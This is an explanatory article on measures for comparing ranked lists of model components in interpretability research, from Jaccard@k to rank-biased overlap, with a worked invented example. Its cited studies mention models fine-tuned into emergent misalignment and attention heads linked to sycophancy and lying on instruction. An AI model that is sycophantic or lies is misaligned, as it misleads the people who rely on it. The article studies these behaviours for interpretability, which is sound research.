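# Choosing similarity measures for ranked lists of model components

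## What is being compared when two models' components are ranked?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its parts. A common first step is to score each part by how much it contributes to some output, then rank the parts by score. Researchers compare these rankings to learn whether two models that do the same task depend on the same parts, or whether a ranking changes during training. This requires a similarity measure, a rule that turns two rankings into a single number.

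The choice of comparison rule can determine how similar two rankings appear. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) compares three copies of one language model, each trained further on one of three datasets of harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme-sports recommendations. It ranks 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each head moved the original model towards misaligned answers. The medical and financial copies share seven of their top ten heads, which suggests close agreement. But the Spearman correlation between their full rankings, computed from the same scores, is 0.46 (1 means identical order and around 0 means unrelated orders), which suggests much looser agreement.

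### Components and their scores

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. The heads and MLP layers take their input from a running total called the residual stream and add their output back to it.

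A component is any part of a model that receives its own score, such as an attention head, a whole attention or MLP layer, or an edge, which carries one part's output into a later part's input. Choosing finer components can make the list much longer. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. The choice of component also affects what seems important. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), where each head consists of 64 channels, counting heads instead of channels raised attention's apparent share of the work by two thirds.

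An attribution score estimates how much a component contributes to a chosen output. The output must be a single number, such as the difference between the scores a model gives to two candidate next words. A component ranking lists components by attribution score, usually by absolute value.

### Reward models, where the scores are exact

A reward model is a network trained on human preferences to give a response one score, which developers then use to train other models. Since its output is already a single number, the bookkeeping is simpler than for a model that chooses among tens of thousands of words. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting such models, starts from the last step of the computation:

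r = w · h + b

Here h is the residual stream at the final token, w is a fixed list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and r is the reward. Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, h is a sum:

h = h_embed + attn₁ + mlp₁ + attn₂ + mlp₂ + … + attn_L + mlp_L

where h_embed is the starting vector for the token and L is the number of layers. Multiplying each term by w splits the reward in the same way:

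r = w · h_embed + Σ (w · attn_ℓ + w · mlp_ℓ) + b

A model with 32 layers thus yields 65 signed contributions, one from the starting vector and two from each layer. A contribution of −0.3 from an MLP layer means that the layer lowered the reward by 0.3. The contributions and b add up exactly to the reward, so comparing their sum with the reward is a simple way to check the code. To study a preference, one subtracts each component's contribution on the rejected response from its contribution on the preferred response, and b cancels.

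The word "exactly" needs qualifying, because transformers normalise h before the last step. In the Llama family of models, to which Nadaf applied the library, this means dividing h by its overall size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. One can fold the gain into w, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) shows for any linear step that follows such a normalisation. The division, however, depends on the whole of h. For a single response it rescales all 65 contributions by the same factor and leaves their order alone, but the factor differs between responses, so it can change a ranking based on differences or averages. Nadaf treats the normalisation as absorbed into w and accepts a small inconsistency.

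The method also needs a linear last step. ArmoRM, one of the reward models in Nadaf's tests, scores a response on 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. It therefore has no single w, and the library uses the average of the 19 directions instead, which makes the contributions approximate.

Even an exact contribution counts only what a component writes directly into the final sum. It leaves out any effect the component has by changing what later components compute, however much the output depends on that effect. *Through the Looking Glass* lists this among the limits of direct scores, along with a bias towards late layers.

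### Scores from patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect by intervening on the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some of a model's activations (its intermediate results) with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. Each component needs its own run, so computing time grows quickly with the number of components. On one graphics processor, Nadaf needed about ten seconds to compute the direct contributions for a preference pair and about half an hour to patch all 64 attention and MLP layers.

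Attribution patching replaces the many runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges under the name edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass through the network. If an edge carries activation z on the original input and z′ on the altered one, its score is

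(z′ − z) · gradient of the output measure at z

The gradient is the rate at which the output measure responds to a small change in the activation, so the score is a linear estimate of patching's effect. The estimate fails when the gradient is near zero at z but the output changes farther from z. To address this, Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs (five in their experiments) before multiplying it by the change in activation.

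These scores are not interchangeable. Syed and colleagues found that, on a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the activation-patching scores they approximate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) report that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change rather than from the patched component itself, so corrections limited to the component help little. Nadaf found that direct contributions can also rank layers quite differently from patching on real reward models.

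Activation patching is the reference for the estimates, but it can also miss effects because it changes one place at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves for idealised connections that such experiments can entirely miss interactions between two components. In a well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. Still, a score describes a component while the rest of the model is in a particular state. Two rankings should use the same kind of score and the same kind of output, or the comparison will reflect differences in method as well as differences between models.

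### How component rankings differ from search results

Several of the standard measures for comparing ranked lists come from web search. A search engine shows ten pages out of an uncounted number, and a page missing from the list might rank eleventh or not at all. A researcher ranking model components can list all N of them before scoring any, whether N is 65 layers and embeddings or 32,491 edges, and can look up the rank of a component that missed the top ten. Knowing N also makes it possible to calculate how much two unrelated rankings would agree by chance, provided both lists draw on the same N components. Haseeb and Tahir scored only heads in layers below the one where they took their measurement, and their 368 candidates are comparable because they used the same layer in all three copies.

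The scores are usually very uneven. In all six language models studied in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a small number of heads have large positive scores and the vast majority score near zero. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports the same concentration in a model that classifies prompts as malicious or benign.

The degree of concentration varies from model to model. In one example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), five heads cover 80% of the total attribution in a model trained to use few attention connections, while the ordinary version needs more than forty. Concentration was much weaker in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), where no single component carried more than 0.1% of the total. A ranking doesn't show these differences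 because it gives only the order of the components.

The many components ranked below the few with large scores form the tail, and their order is mostly noise. Syed and colleagues scored the edges of GPT-2 small on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. Earlier work had identified the subnetwork responsible for this task, called its circuit. Only six edges outside that circuit scored beyond ±0.25, so tens of thousands of edges scored between −0.25 and 0.25.

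Each score is an average over inputs, and the values being averaged vary a lot from one input to the next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed exact patching effects for every edge of GPT-2 small and found standard deviations often close to half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Edges with adjacent ranks in the tail have scores that differ by far less than these standard deviations, and a fresh set of prompts will reorder many of them.

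Scores also have signs, since a head can push the output up or down. Sorting by absolute value puts strong heads of both kinds near the top. This is useful because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, sorting by the signed score would discard components that matter because they hurt performance. But two models can then share a top component that raises the output in one and lowers it in the other, and the ranking will not show the difference. Signs can also change within one model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes edges whose EAP-IG scores were positive on some samples of a task's data and negative on others.

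Scores can also tie, most often at zero. Connections that a sparse attention layer leaves inactive score exactly zero. A poor choice of output measure can make every edge tie. If a researcher runs EAP with a measure of how far the patched model's predictions diverge from the original's, every edge scores zero, because the divergence is at its minimum before any patching and the gradient there is zero. A sorting routine will still return a complete ranking, even though the edges have equal scores.

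### When the same name means the same component

Comparing two ranked lists assumes that a name refers to the same component in both. L21.h04, for example, is head 4 in layer 21, counting from zero, but the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. The layer adds its heads' outputs together, and the order of addition doesn't matter, so shuffling the heads doesn't change what the network computes. Li and Shen describe this symmetry for heads and show that it also holds for the hidden units inside an MLP layer. There is therefore no reason to expect heads with the same number to correspond in two networks that start from different random weights.

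The safest comparison uses a single model and two data samples, because the component names refer to the same weights in both lists and any difference between the lists comes from the inputs. That difference is a useful baseline for comparing two models, since a gap between them means little if a single model's lists differ by as much when the prompts change.

Components also keep their names across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of one training run. Training alters a head's weights step by step but not its position in the model. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (Ha, Anik and colleagues, 2026) relied on this to follow individual heads of video-generating models through as many as 60 checkpoints. If a head's function changes between checkpoints, that is a finding about the head, not the result of mistaking one head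 for another.

Developers commonly build a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model, and two reward models that began as copies of the same language model share its component numbering. Haseeb and Tahir's three copies are not reward models, but they show how closely heads with the same number can correspond across copies. Three heads appear in the top five of every copy, and when the researchers transplanted the outputs of those heads from one copy into another, they recovered on average between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect. If the base models differ, heads with the same number need not correspond. Whole layers are easier to match because each depth has just one attention layer and one MLP layer, but layers at the same depth need not have the same function.

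Reward models also differ in units. Nadaf measured differences in reward that were about a hundred times larger in one model than in the other. A ranking discards the units, which is one reason to compare ranks.

If two models were trained with different seeds, heads with the same name may or may not correspond. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, which may include the initial weights, the order of the data or the sampling of the data. If two runs fine-tune the same base model with different data orders, the names still match. If the seed also sets the initial weights of the whole network, they do not, and researchers must first pair up heads by what they do. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing attention patterns.

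### Five small models

An invented example helps show how the measures differ. Five models, A to E, have the same ten components, named a to j in every model. All scores are positive, and no two components in a model have the same score.

| Component | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.6 |
| b | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| d | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
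| e | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| f | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 2.1 |
| g | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| h | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| i | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| j | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

Model A has the usual shape, with one dominant component, a few that matter and a tail of small ones. Model B gives the same ten scores to the components in the order e, d, c, b, a, f, g, h, i, j, so A's top five are still the top five, but in reverse order. Model C swaps only a and f, so the component with the largest score in A, about 44% of the total, now contributes almost nothing. Model D swaps only e and f, which have small scores and are next to each other in the middle of A's list. Model E keeps A's order but spreads the scores almost evenly, so its first component contributes only about one and a half times as much as its last, compared with a hundred times in A.

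Which of B, C, D and E is most like A may well depend on whether you want to know which components to examine first or how the work is divided among them.

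## What does counting shared top components show, and what does it hide?

The simplest way to compare two component rankings is to cut both off at the same rank, k, and count the components that appear in both top-k sets. Two measures use this shared count, m. The overlap fraction is m/k. Jaccard@k divides m by the size of the union, which contains every component that appears in at least one of the sets. Adding the sizes of the two sets gives 2k but counts each shared component twice, so the union has 2k − m members and

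J = m / (2k − m)

The overlap fraction (m/k) and Jaccard (J) both run from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical sets). Each can be computed from the other, since m/k = 2J/(1 + J), but Jaccard is lower except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. Haseeb and Tahir's seven shared heads out of ten give an overlap fraction of 0.7 but a Jaccard of 0.54. Anyone comparing figures from different papers needs to check which measure each paper uses.

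Jaccard is also a coarse measure. At k = 10 it can take only eleven values, and they are unevenly spaced. The first shared component adds 0.05 and the tenth adds 0.18. Eight shared components give 0.667 and nine give 0.818, so one component can account for a gap of 0.15 between two results. Converting the values back to counts makes them easier to read. Nadaf compared the ten components that contributed most to a reward model's preferences on helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In one model, the Jaccard values between these qualities ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, so any two qualities shared nine or ten components. In ArmoRM they ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, so any two shared six to eight.

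### The five models at k = 5

The top five components of model A are a, b, c, d and e. Comparing them with the top five of the other models gives:

| Comparison | Top five of the other model | Shared | Overlap fraction | Jaccard@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | e, d, c, b, a | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A–C | f, b, c, d, e | 4 | 0.8 | 0.667 |
| A–D | a, b, c, d, f | 4 | 0.8 | 0.667 |
| A–E | a, b, c, d, e | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

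Counting shared top components rates models C and D as equally similar to A, even though C's top five lacks A's dominant component and D's lacks one that supplies only about 4% of A's total score. In a real reward model, Nadaf measured the three largest contributions on one helpfulness pair as 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. Replacing the largest contributor in the top ten would lower Jaccard by as much as replacing the tenth.

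Model B gets a perfect 1.0 although its top five components are in the opposite order. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) reject plain set overlap in *Comparing Top k Lists*, a mathematical study of ways to compare search results, because it would treat two top-ten lists as very close even if one were the reverse of the other. Model E also gets 1.0, although its component scores are much flatter.

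Counting also ignores everything below the cut-off, so its result can differ sharply from a correlation over the whole list. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads by how much their output changed between contrasting prompts, once for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and once for lying on instruction. In Phi-4, the two rankings share only 10 of their top 40 heads, although the Spearman correlation over all 1,600 heads is 0.89. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation is almost the same, 0.91, but the rankings share 25 of their top 34 heads. Haseeb and Tahir, by contrast, found closer agreement at the top than over the whole list.

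### The cliff at the cut-off

Counting shared top-k components gives full weight to the component at rank k and none to the one at rank k + 1, however close their scores are. In model E, component e scores 2.2 and component f scores 2.1. If a new sample of prompts swapped those two scores, Jaccard@5 between the old and new rankings of the same model would be 0.667, the same value as for A and C. The risk of such a change grows as k moves into the tail.

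The cut-off also makes large and small changes in rank look alike. Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching on GPT-2's name-completion task, using a cut-off of 20 heads, the size of the known circuit. Attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20. They examine one head that ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A head that slipped from 20th to 21st would have reduced the overlap by the same amount. Their correction raised the head to 12th and recovered all 20 heads, so the overlap was perfect even though the head was still five places too low.

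Comparing overlap at several cut-offs, as some studies of base and instruction-tuned models do, shows whether a result depends on the choice of cut-off. Checking the scores on either side of a cut-off also helps, because if they are nearly equal, a missing component near the cut-off means little.

### Choosing k

The choice of k can change the result completely. For models A and B, Jaccard is 0 at k = 2, 0.2 at k = 3 and 1 at k = 5. At k = 10 it is 1 for any pair of models, because both sets contain every component.

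Many researchers compare a round number of top components, such as ten. This is easy to report, but the same number covers very different shares of different lists. Ten components are 15% of the 65 in a 32-layer reward model, 7% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small and 0.03% of its edges.

Pandey instead sets k to the square root of N, the length of the list, rounded up. That gives 15 of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 72 of the 5,120 in Llama-3.1-70B. Pandey uses this rule because two unrelated rankings share k²/N components on average, which is about one at this cut-off whatever the size of the model. With this rule, the rankings for sycophancy and for judging false statements share between 40% and 87% of their top heads across twelve models. The square root makes models of different sizes easier to compare, but the cut-off doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. In Gemma-2-2B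 and Phi-4, where the rule selects 15 and 40 heads, Pandey found that one or two of the shared heads were enough to restore the normal level of sycophancy.

A cut-off based on the scores adapts to each model. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report one of their own internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. They tested whether the same attention heads carry both values the model computed itself and values the researchers substituted. They disabled heads one at a time, scored each by how much the reports worsened, and kept the top-scoring heads until their scores added up to half the total.

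In the invented example, this rule selects two components in model A (15 out of 22.5) and five in model E (12.0 out of 21.5). Jaccard between the two sets is 2/5, or 0.4, although A and E rank every component identically. The low value comes from a real difference in how concentrated the scores are, but it looks like a disagreement about which components matter.

It is clearer to report concentration separately. Because the number of candidate heads varied between their models, Tang and colleagues considered any fixed threshold hard to choose, whether a count or a share. They also calculated an effective number of heads:

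(Σs)² / Σs²

where s is a head's score. If n heads have equal scores and the rest have zero, the formula gives n. It gives 3.6 for model A and 9.8 for model E. Negative scores complicate any calculation of this kind. When Tang and colleagues counted only heads that helped the reports, substituted values depended on fewer heads than natural ones. When they used absolute values, which brought in heads that made the reports worse, substituted values depended on more.

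A researcher can also set the cut-off by experiment, starting from a run in which the behaviour has disappeared and restoring components in rank order until the behaviour returns to an agreed level. The resulting set has a clear meaning, but finding it takes many runs, and it may be too small for a useful comparison. At k = 1, for example, Jaccard can only be 0 or 1. Components may also be redundant. In 70-billion-parameter models, Pandey found that restoring the shared heads was enough to bring the behaviour back, but replacing their outputs with averages did not reliably disrupt it, which suggests that other heads can do the same job. If several different small sets can each restore the behaviour, low overlap between two of them is weak evidence that the models differ.

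### Sets of unequal size

Cut-offs based on scores or behaviour usually produce sets of different sizes, which limits how high Jaccard can be. If one set has s members and the other has k, where k is larger, they share at most s members and their union has at least k. Jaccard therefore cannot exceed s/k, even when the larger set contains all of the smaller one.

Overlooking this ceiling can reverse a conclusion. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied heads that copy information from a long input while a model writes its answer. For each generated token, they identified the heads that were copying, about 13 on average in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared these active heads with a fixed list of the heads that copy most often overall. Mean Jaccard was 0.35 with the top 20 on the fixed list, 0.21 with the top 50 and 0.12 with the top 100. They took the decline as evidence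 that even the longer lists missed most of the active heads.

The reported numbers support the opposite conclusion. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the average Jaccard similarity cannot exceed 0.13, and the measured value was 0.1236. Since the union always has at least 100 members, the list must have contained at least 12.4 of the 13 active heads on average. By the same calculation, the list contained at least 89% of the active heads in each of the five models tested. The active heads do change from one token to the next, but nearly all of them come from the top 100.

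The overlap coefficient avoids the ceiling by dividing m by the size of the smaller set. It would be about 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B here, and it is 1 for the half-of-total sets of models A and E. But it can be high just because one list is long enough to include almost any shorter one. Whichever measure a paper uses, readers need the sizes of both sets to interpret it.

### When membership is the question

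A set measure is the right choice when a claim concerns only which components are in the set. For example, Pandey ablated all the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B at once by setting their outputs to zero, and sycophancy rose from 28% to 81% while accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The order of the heads did not affect this experiment, so a measure sensitive to order would have added nothing. Order is also irrelevant to a monitoring system that records a fixed list of heads. In both cases, k can be the number of components the researcher is able to ablate or monitor.

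Sometimes only one side of a comparison is ranked. For instance, a published circuit is often just a set of heads, while a new attribution method produces a ranking. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) sorts the measures used in search research by whether each side is a set or a ranking. It makes sense to check which case applies before choosing a measure.

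### Average overlap

Counting shared components at every depth, instead of only at k, brings order back into the comparison. Average overlap is the mean of the overlap fractions at depths 1 to k:

AO = (1/k) · (m₁/1 + m₂/2 + … + m_k/k)

where m_d is the number of components shared by the two top-d sets. For the five models at k = 5 the calculation is:

| Depth | A–B | A–C | A–D | A–E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
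| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average overlap | 0.417 | 0.543 | 0.96 | 1 |

The reversed list is now the least similar to A, and C and D are far apart. If a component from outside the top k replaces the one at rank r, the lists share one fewer component at every depth from r to k, and average overlap falls by (1/r + … + 1/k)/k. At k = 5, it falls by 0.457 if the first component is replaced and by 0.04 if the fifth is. Model E still has an average overlap of 1 because the measure uses only the order of the components, not their scores.

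Fagin and colleagues define the same quantity as a distance, called the intersection metric. At each depth d, they count the components that appear in only one of the two sets and divide by 2d, then average the results over all depths, which gives 1 − AO. Because it is a metric, it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rankings is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Using every possible top-ten list drawn from 20 items, they also tested how much knowing either this distance or plain set distance reduces uncertainty about the other. They measured uncertainty about the first two digits of a value on a scale where 2 means complete uncertainty. Knowing the set distance left an uncertainty of 1.41 about the intersection metric, while knowing the intersection metric left only 0.58 about the set distance.

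Average overlap still depends on k. Extending the comparison from five components to ten raises A–B from 0.417 to 0.708 and A–C from 0.543 to 0.772, because the two top-d sets in each pair are identical from depth six onwards. In complete rankings of the same N components, the sets always become identical by depth N. The depths don't have to count equally. Fagin and colleagues note that any positive weights that add up to one also produce a metric, so a measure can give most of the weight to the first few depths.

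## How does rank-biased overlap weight the top of the list?

Rank-biased overlap (RBO), like average overlap, averages the overlap fractions at every depth, but it weights the depths unequally and has no cut-off. The first depth gets the largest weight, and each later depth gets a fixed fraction of the weight before it. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010, *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*) designed it mainly for search results. They found no existing measure that met all three of their requirements: it had to compare lists with only some members in common, give high ranks more weight than low ones, and have upper and lower bounds that could only tighten as more of the lists was seen.

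When a researcher has scored all N components, both lists are complete and have the same members, so the first and last demands matter mainly when a paper publishes only its top ten or twenty. Researchers usually apply RBO to components because it gives more weight to the top of the list.

### Definition

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

Here A_d is the overlap fraction at depth d, and p is the persistence, a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. The weights (1 − p)p^(d−1) add up to 1, so RBO runs from 0 (nothing shared at any depth) to 1 (identical order).

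The parameter p is called "persistence" after an imagined reader who compares two lists from the top. At each depth, the reader checks the overlap, then continues to the next depth with probability p or stops with probability 1 − p. RBO is the average overlap fraction at the depth where the reader stops. The average stopping depth is 1/(1 − p). *On the Extrapolation of Rank-Biased Overlap and the Assumption of Constant Agreement* (Yordanov, 2024) gives this as 5, 10 and 20 ranks for p = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95.

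For models A and C from the invented example, which differ only in that a and f have swapped places, the sum at p = 0.9 is:

| Depth | Weight | Overlap fraction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0900 | 0.5 | 0.0450 |
| 3 | 0.0810 | 0.667 | 0.0540 |
| 4 | 0.0729 | 0.75 | 0.0547 |
| 5 | 0.0656 | 0.8 | 0.0525 |
| 6 and deeper | 0.5905 | 1 | 0.5905 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.797 |

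The last row needs a convention for depths beyond 10, because the lists end there but rank-biased overlap sums over infinitely many depths. Both lists contain the same ten components, so agreement is complete at depth 10, and the calculation treats it as complete at every greater depth.

The four comparisons come out as follows:

| Comparison | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B (top five reversed) | 0.151 | 0.738 | 0.943 |
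| A–C (first and sixth swapped) | 0.311 | 0.797 | 0.955 |
| A–D (fifth and sixth swapped) | 0.994 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| A–E (same order, flatter scores) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The models are in the same order at all three values of p, but the gaps vary widely. A–B looks like near-total disagreement at p = 0.5 and near-perfect agreement at p = 0.98.

### How much weight the first ranks carry

At p = 0.9, the weights of the first ten depths add up to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The first ten ranks have more influence on the score than this, because a component that both lists place in their top ten also counts towards the overlap at every depth beyond ten.

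Chládek (2025), in *A Probabilistic Account of the Uncertainty Due to Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, makes this easier to handle by rewriting RBO as a sum over shared components instead of depths. A component starts to count at the depth where it has appeared in both lists, which is the worse of its two ranks. If that rank is M, the component contributes

K(M) = ((1 − p)/p) · Σ p^d/d, summed over d = M, M + 1, M + 2, …

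At p = 0.9, a component that ranks first in both lists contributes 0.256, and one whose worse rank is 5 contributes 0.066. The first ten contributions add up to 0.856. In other words, two very long lists with the same top ten in the same order and nothing else in common would have an RBO of 0.856. In general, the first n ranks carry

Rank-biased overlap gives the first n ranks a combined share of the total weight equal to W(n) = 1 − pⁿ + n · ((1 − p)/p) · [ln(1/(1 − p)) − Σ pⁱ/i], where the sum runs from i = 1 to n. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more of the weight at the top of the list.

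| p | Average stopping depth | First rank | First 5 | First 10 | First 20 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 26% | 67% | 86% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 8% | 27% | 42% | 61% | 85% |

For each p in the table, the ranks down to the average stopping depth carry between 85% and 89% of the weight. So for a published p, most of the result comes from the first 1/(1 − p) ranks.

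### Truncated lists

If a paper prints only the top k of each ranking, a reader can compute only a partial sum S, the weighted sum over those k depths. S underestimates RBO because the components already shared keep counting at every later depth. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) describe the three values that Webber and colleagues defined for this situation.

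The lower bound assumes that the unseen parts of the lists have nothing in common with each other or with what is visible. If X_k components are shared at depth k, it equals

S + X_k · ((1 − p)/p) · [ln(1/(1 − p)) − Σ pⁱ/i], summed over i = 1 to k.

The upper bound assumes that every unmatched component turns up in the other list as early as possible, and that the lists agree completely from then on. The gap between the bounds is the residual. As k grows, the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises. The extrapolated value is a single estimate between them, which assumes that the overlap fraction at depth k continues forever. For two lists of equal length it is

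S + pᵏ · A_k

Cutting the invented rankings at five gives these values at p = 0.9:

| Comparison | Partial sum | Lower bound | Extrapolated | Upper bound | Full lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.147 | 0.410 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| A–C | 0.206 | 0.416 | 0.679 | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| A–D | 0.396 | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| A–E | 0.410 | 0.672 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With extrapolation, B appears closer to A than C does, but in the full lists C is closer. The top fives of A and C share four of their five members, so extrapolation keeps their agreement at 0.8 for all later depths. In the full lists, their agreement rises to 1 at depth six, where each list adds the component it was missing.

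Yordanov warns about this kind of error. Agreement may be low in the visible part and then climb towards 1, as it always eventually does for complete rankings of the same N components. The error is largest when the visible part is short and p is close to 1.

*On Rank-Biased Overlap with Finite and Conjoint Domains* (Kriebel, 2024) defines a version of RBO for finite lists of known length N. It stops the sum at N and divides by 1 − pᴺ so that the remaining weights add up to 1. When only the top of each list is visible, it assumes the overlap fraction rises in equal steps from its last visible value to its known final value, which is 1 when both lists have the same members. With N = 10 and p = 0.9, the top fives give 0.597 for A–B and 0.655 for A–C, which is the right order. The same formula gives 0.597 and 0.688 on the full lists.

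Software packages differ in which value they return. The toolkit that Moffat and colleagues released returns the lower bound as its score, along with the upper bound. According to Corsi and Urbano, papers usually report the extrapolated value. For two identical top-ten lists at p = 0.9, the extrapolated value is 1 and the lower bound is 0.856, so a reported RBO of 0.86 for two top-ten lists may mean that they agree perfectly.

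Anyone with the full scores can avoid the problem by computing RBO over all N components.

### Reversed and unrelated rankings

Even with complete lists, an RBO value is hard to interpret without knowing N. When a list of ten components is compared with its reverse, the top-d sets share nothing until depth 6, but RBO at p = 0.9 is still 0.512. More than two thirds of that value comes from depths beyond the end of the list, which carry 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the weight and count as complete agreement. Kriebel's version removes this part and gives 0.250. At p = 0.5, where almost no weight lies that deep, ordinary RBO is 0.016.

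The longer the list, the less weight rank-biased overlap gives to ranks beyond its end, and this weight shrinks faster when p is smaller. For the 65 contributions of a 32-layer reward model, it is 0.1% at p = 0.9 but 27% at p = 0.98.

Unrelated rankings also score above zero. If two complete rankings of N components have nothing to do with each other, their top-d sets share d²/N components on average, so the expected overlap fraction at depth d is d/N. Putting this into the sum, with complete agreement after depth N, gives

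expected RBO = (1 − pᴺ) / ((1 − p) · N)

When N is large, pᴺ is close to zero and the chance level is about 1/((1 − p)N), the average stopping depth divided by the number of components. For some of the list lengths that have come up so far, it is:

| Components | N | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 | 0.200 | 0.651 | 0.915 |
| Layers of a reward model | 65 | 0.031 | 0.154 | 0.562 |
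| Heads of GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.014 | 0.069 | 0.328 |
| Haseeb and Tahir's heads | 368 | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.136 |
| Edges of GPT-2 small | 32,491 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.002 |

The first row shows that, in the invented example, the 0.738 for A–B at p = 0.9 is only a little above what two shuffled lists would give, and the 0.151 at p = 0.5 is below the shuffled value. An RBO of 0.3 would be strong evidence of similarity for 368 heads at p = 0.9, but slightly less than chance for 144 heads at p = 0.98.

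RBO does not correct for this. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, contrast RBO with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation for which 0 means no relationship. They knew of no such reference value for RBO, which made its bounds hard to interpret. For complete rankings of the same N components, the formula above gives that value.

### How changes in order affect RBO

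One minus RBO is a metric, because it is a weighted version of Fagin and colleagues' intersection metric. The distances from A to B and from A to C therefore limit how far apart B and C can be. At p = 0.9, A is 0.262 from B and 0.203 from C, so B and C are at most 0.465 apart and their RBO is at least 0.535.

Swapping the components at ranks r and r + 1 changes the overlap only at depth r and lowers RBO by (1 − p)p^(r−1)/r. At p = 0.9, this is 0.1 for the first and second components, 0.013 for the fifth and sixth, and 0.004 for the tenth and eleventh. The effect shrinks gradually down the list, whereas a top-ten count changes only when a swap crosses the boundary between ranks 10 and 11.

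However, RBO depends on order only through the overlap, so some differences in order barely change it. A component's contribution depends only on the worse of its two ranks, so one that ranks 1st in one model and 6th in another contributes exactly as much as one that ranks 5th and 6th. Swapping a and f lowers RBO more than swapping e and f because it leaves e in place instead of a. In A–D, a ranks first in both lists and contributes 0.256, while in A–C, e ranks fifth in both and contributes only 0.066. The swapped components contribute the amount for rank 6 in both comparisons, so this gap of 0.190 is the whole difference between the two RBO values.

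Rank-biased overlap (RBO) barely distinguishes a large fall from a very large one. At p = 0.9, a top component that drops to 50th place in the other model contributes about 0.0001 to the score, and one that drops to 300th contributes practically nothing. RBO is therefore the wrong measure for studying how far a component moved.

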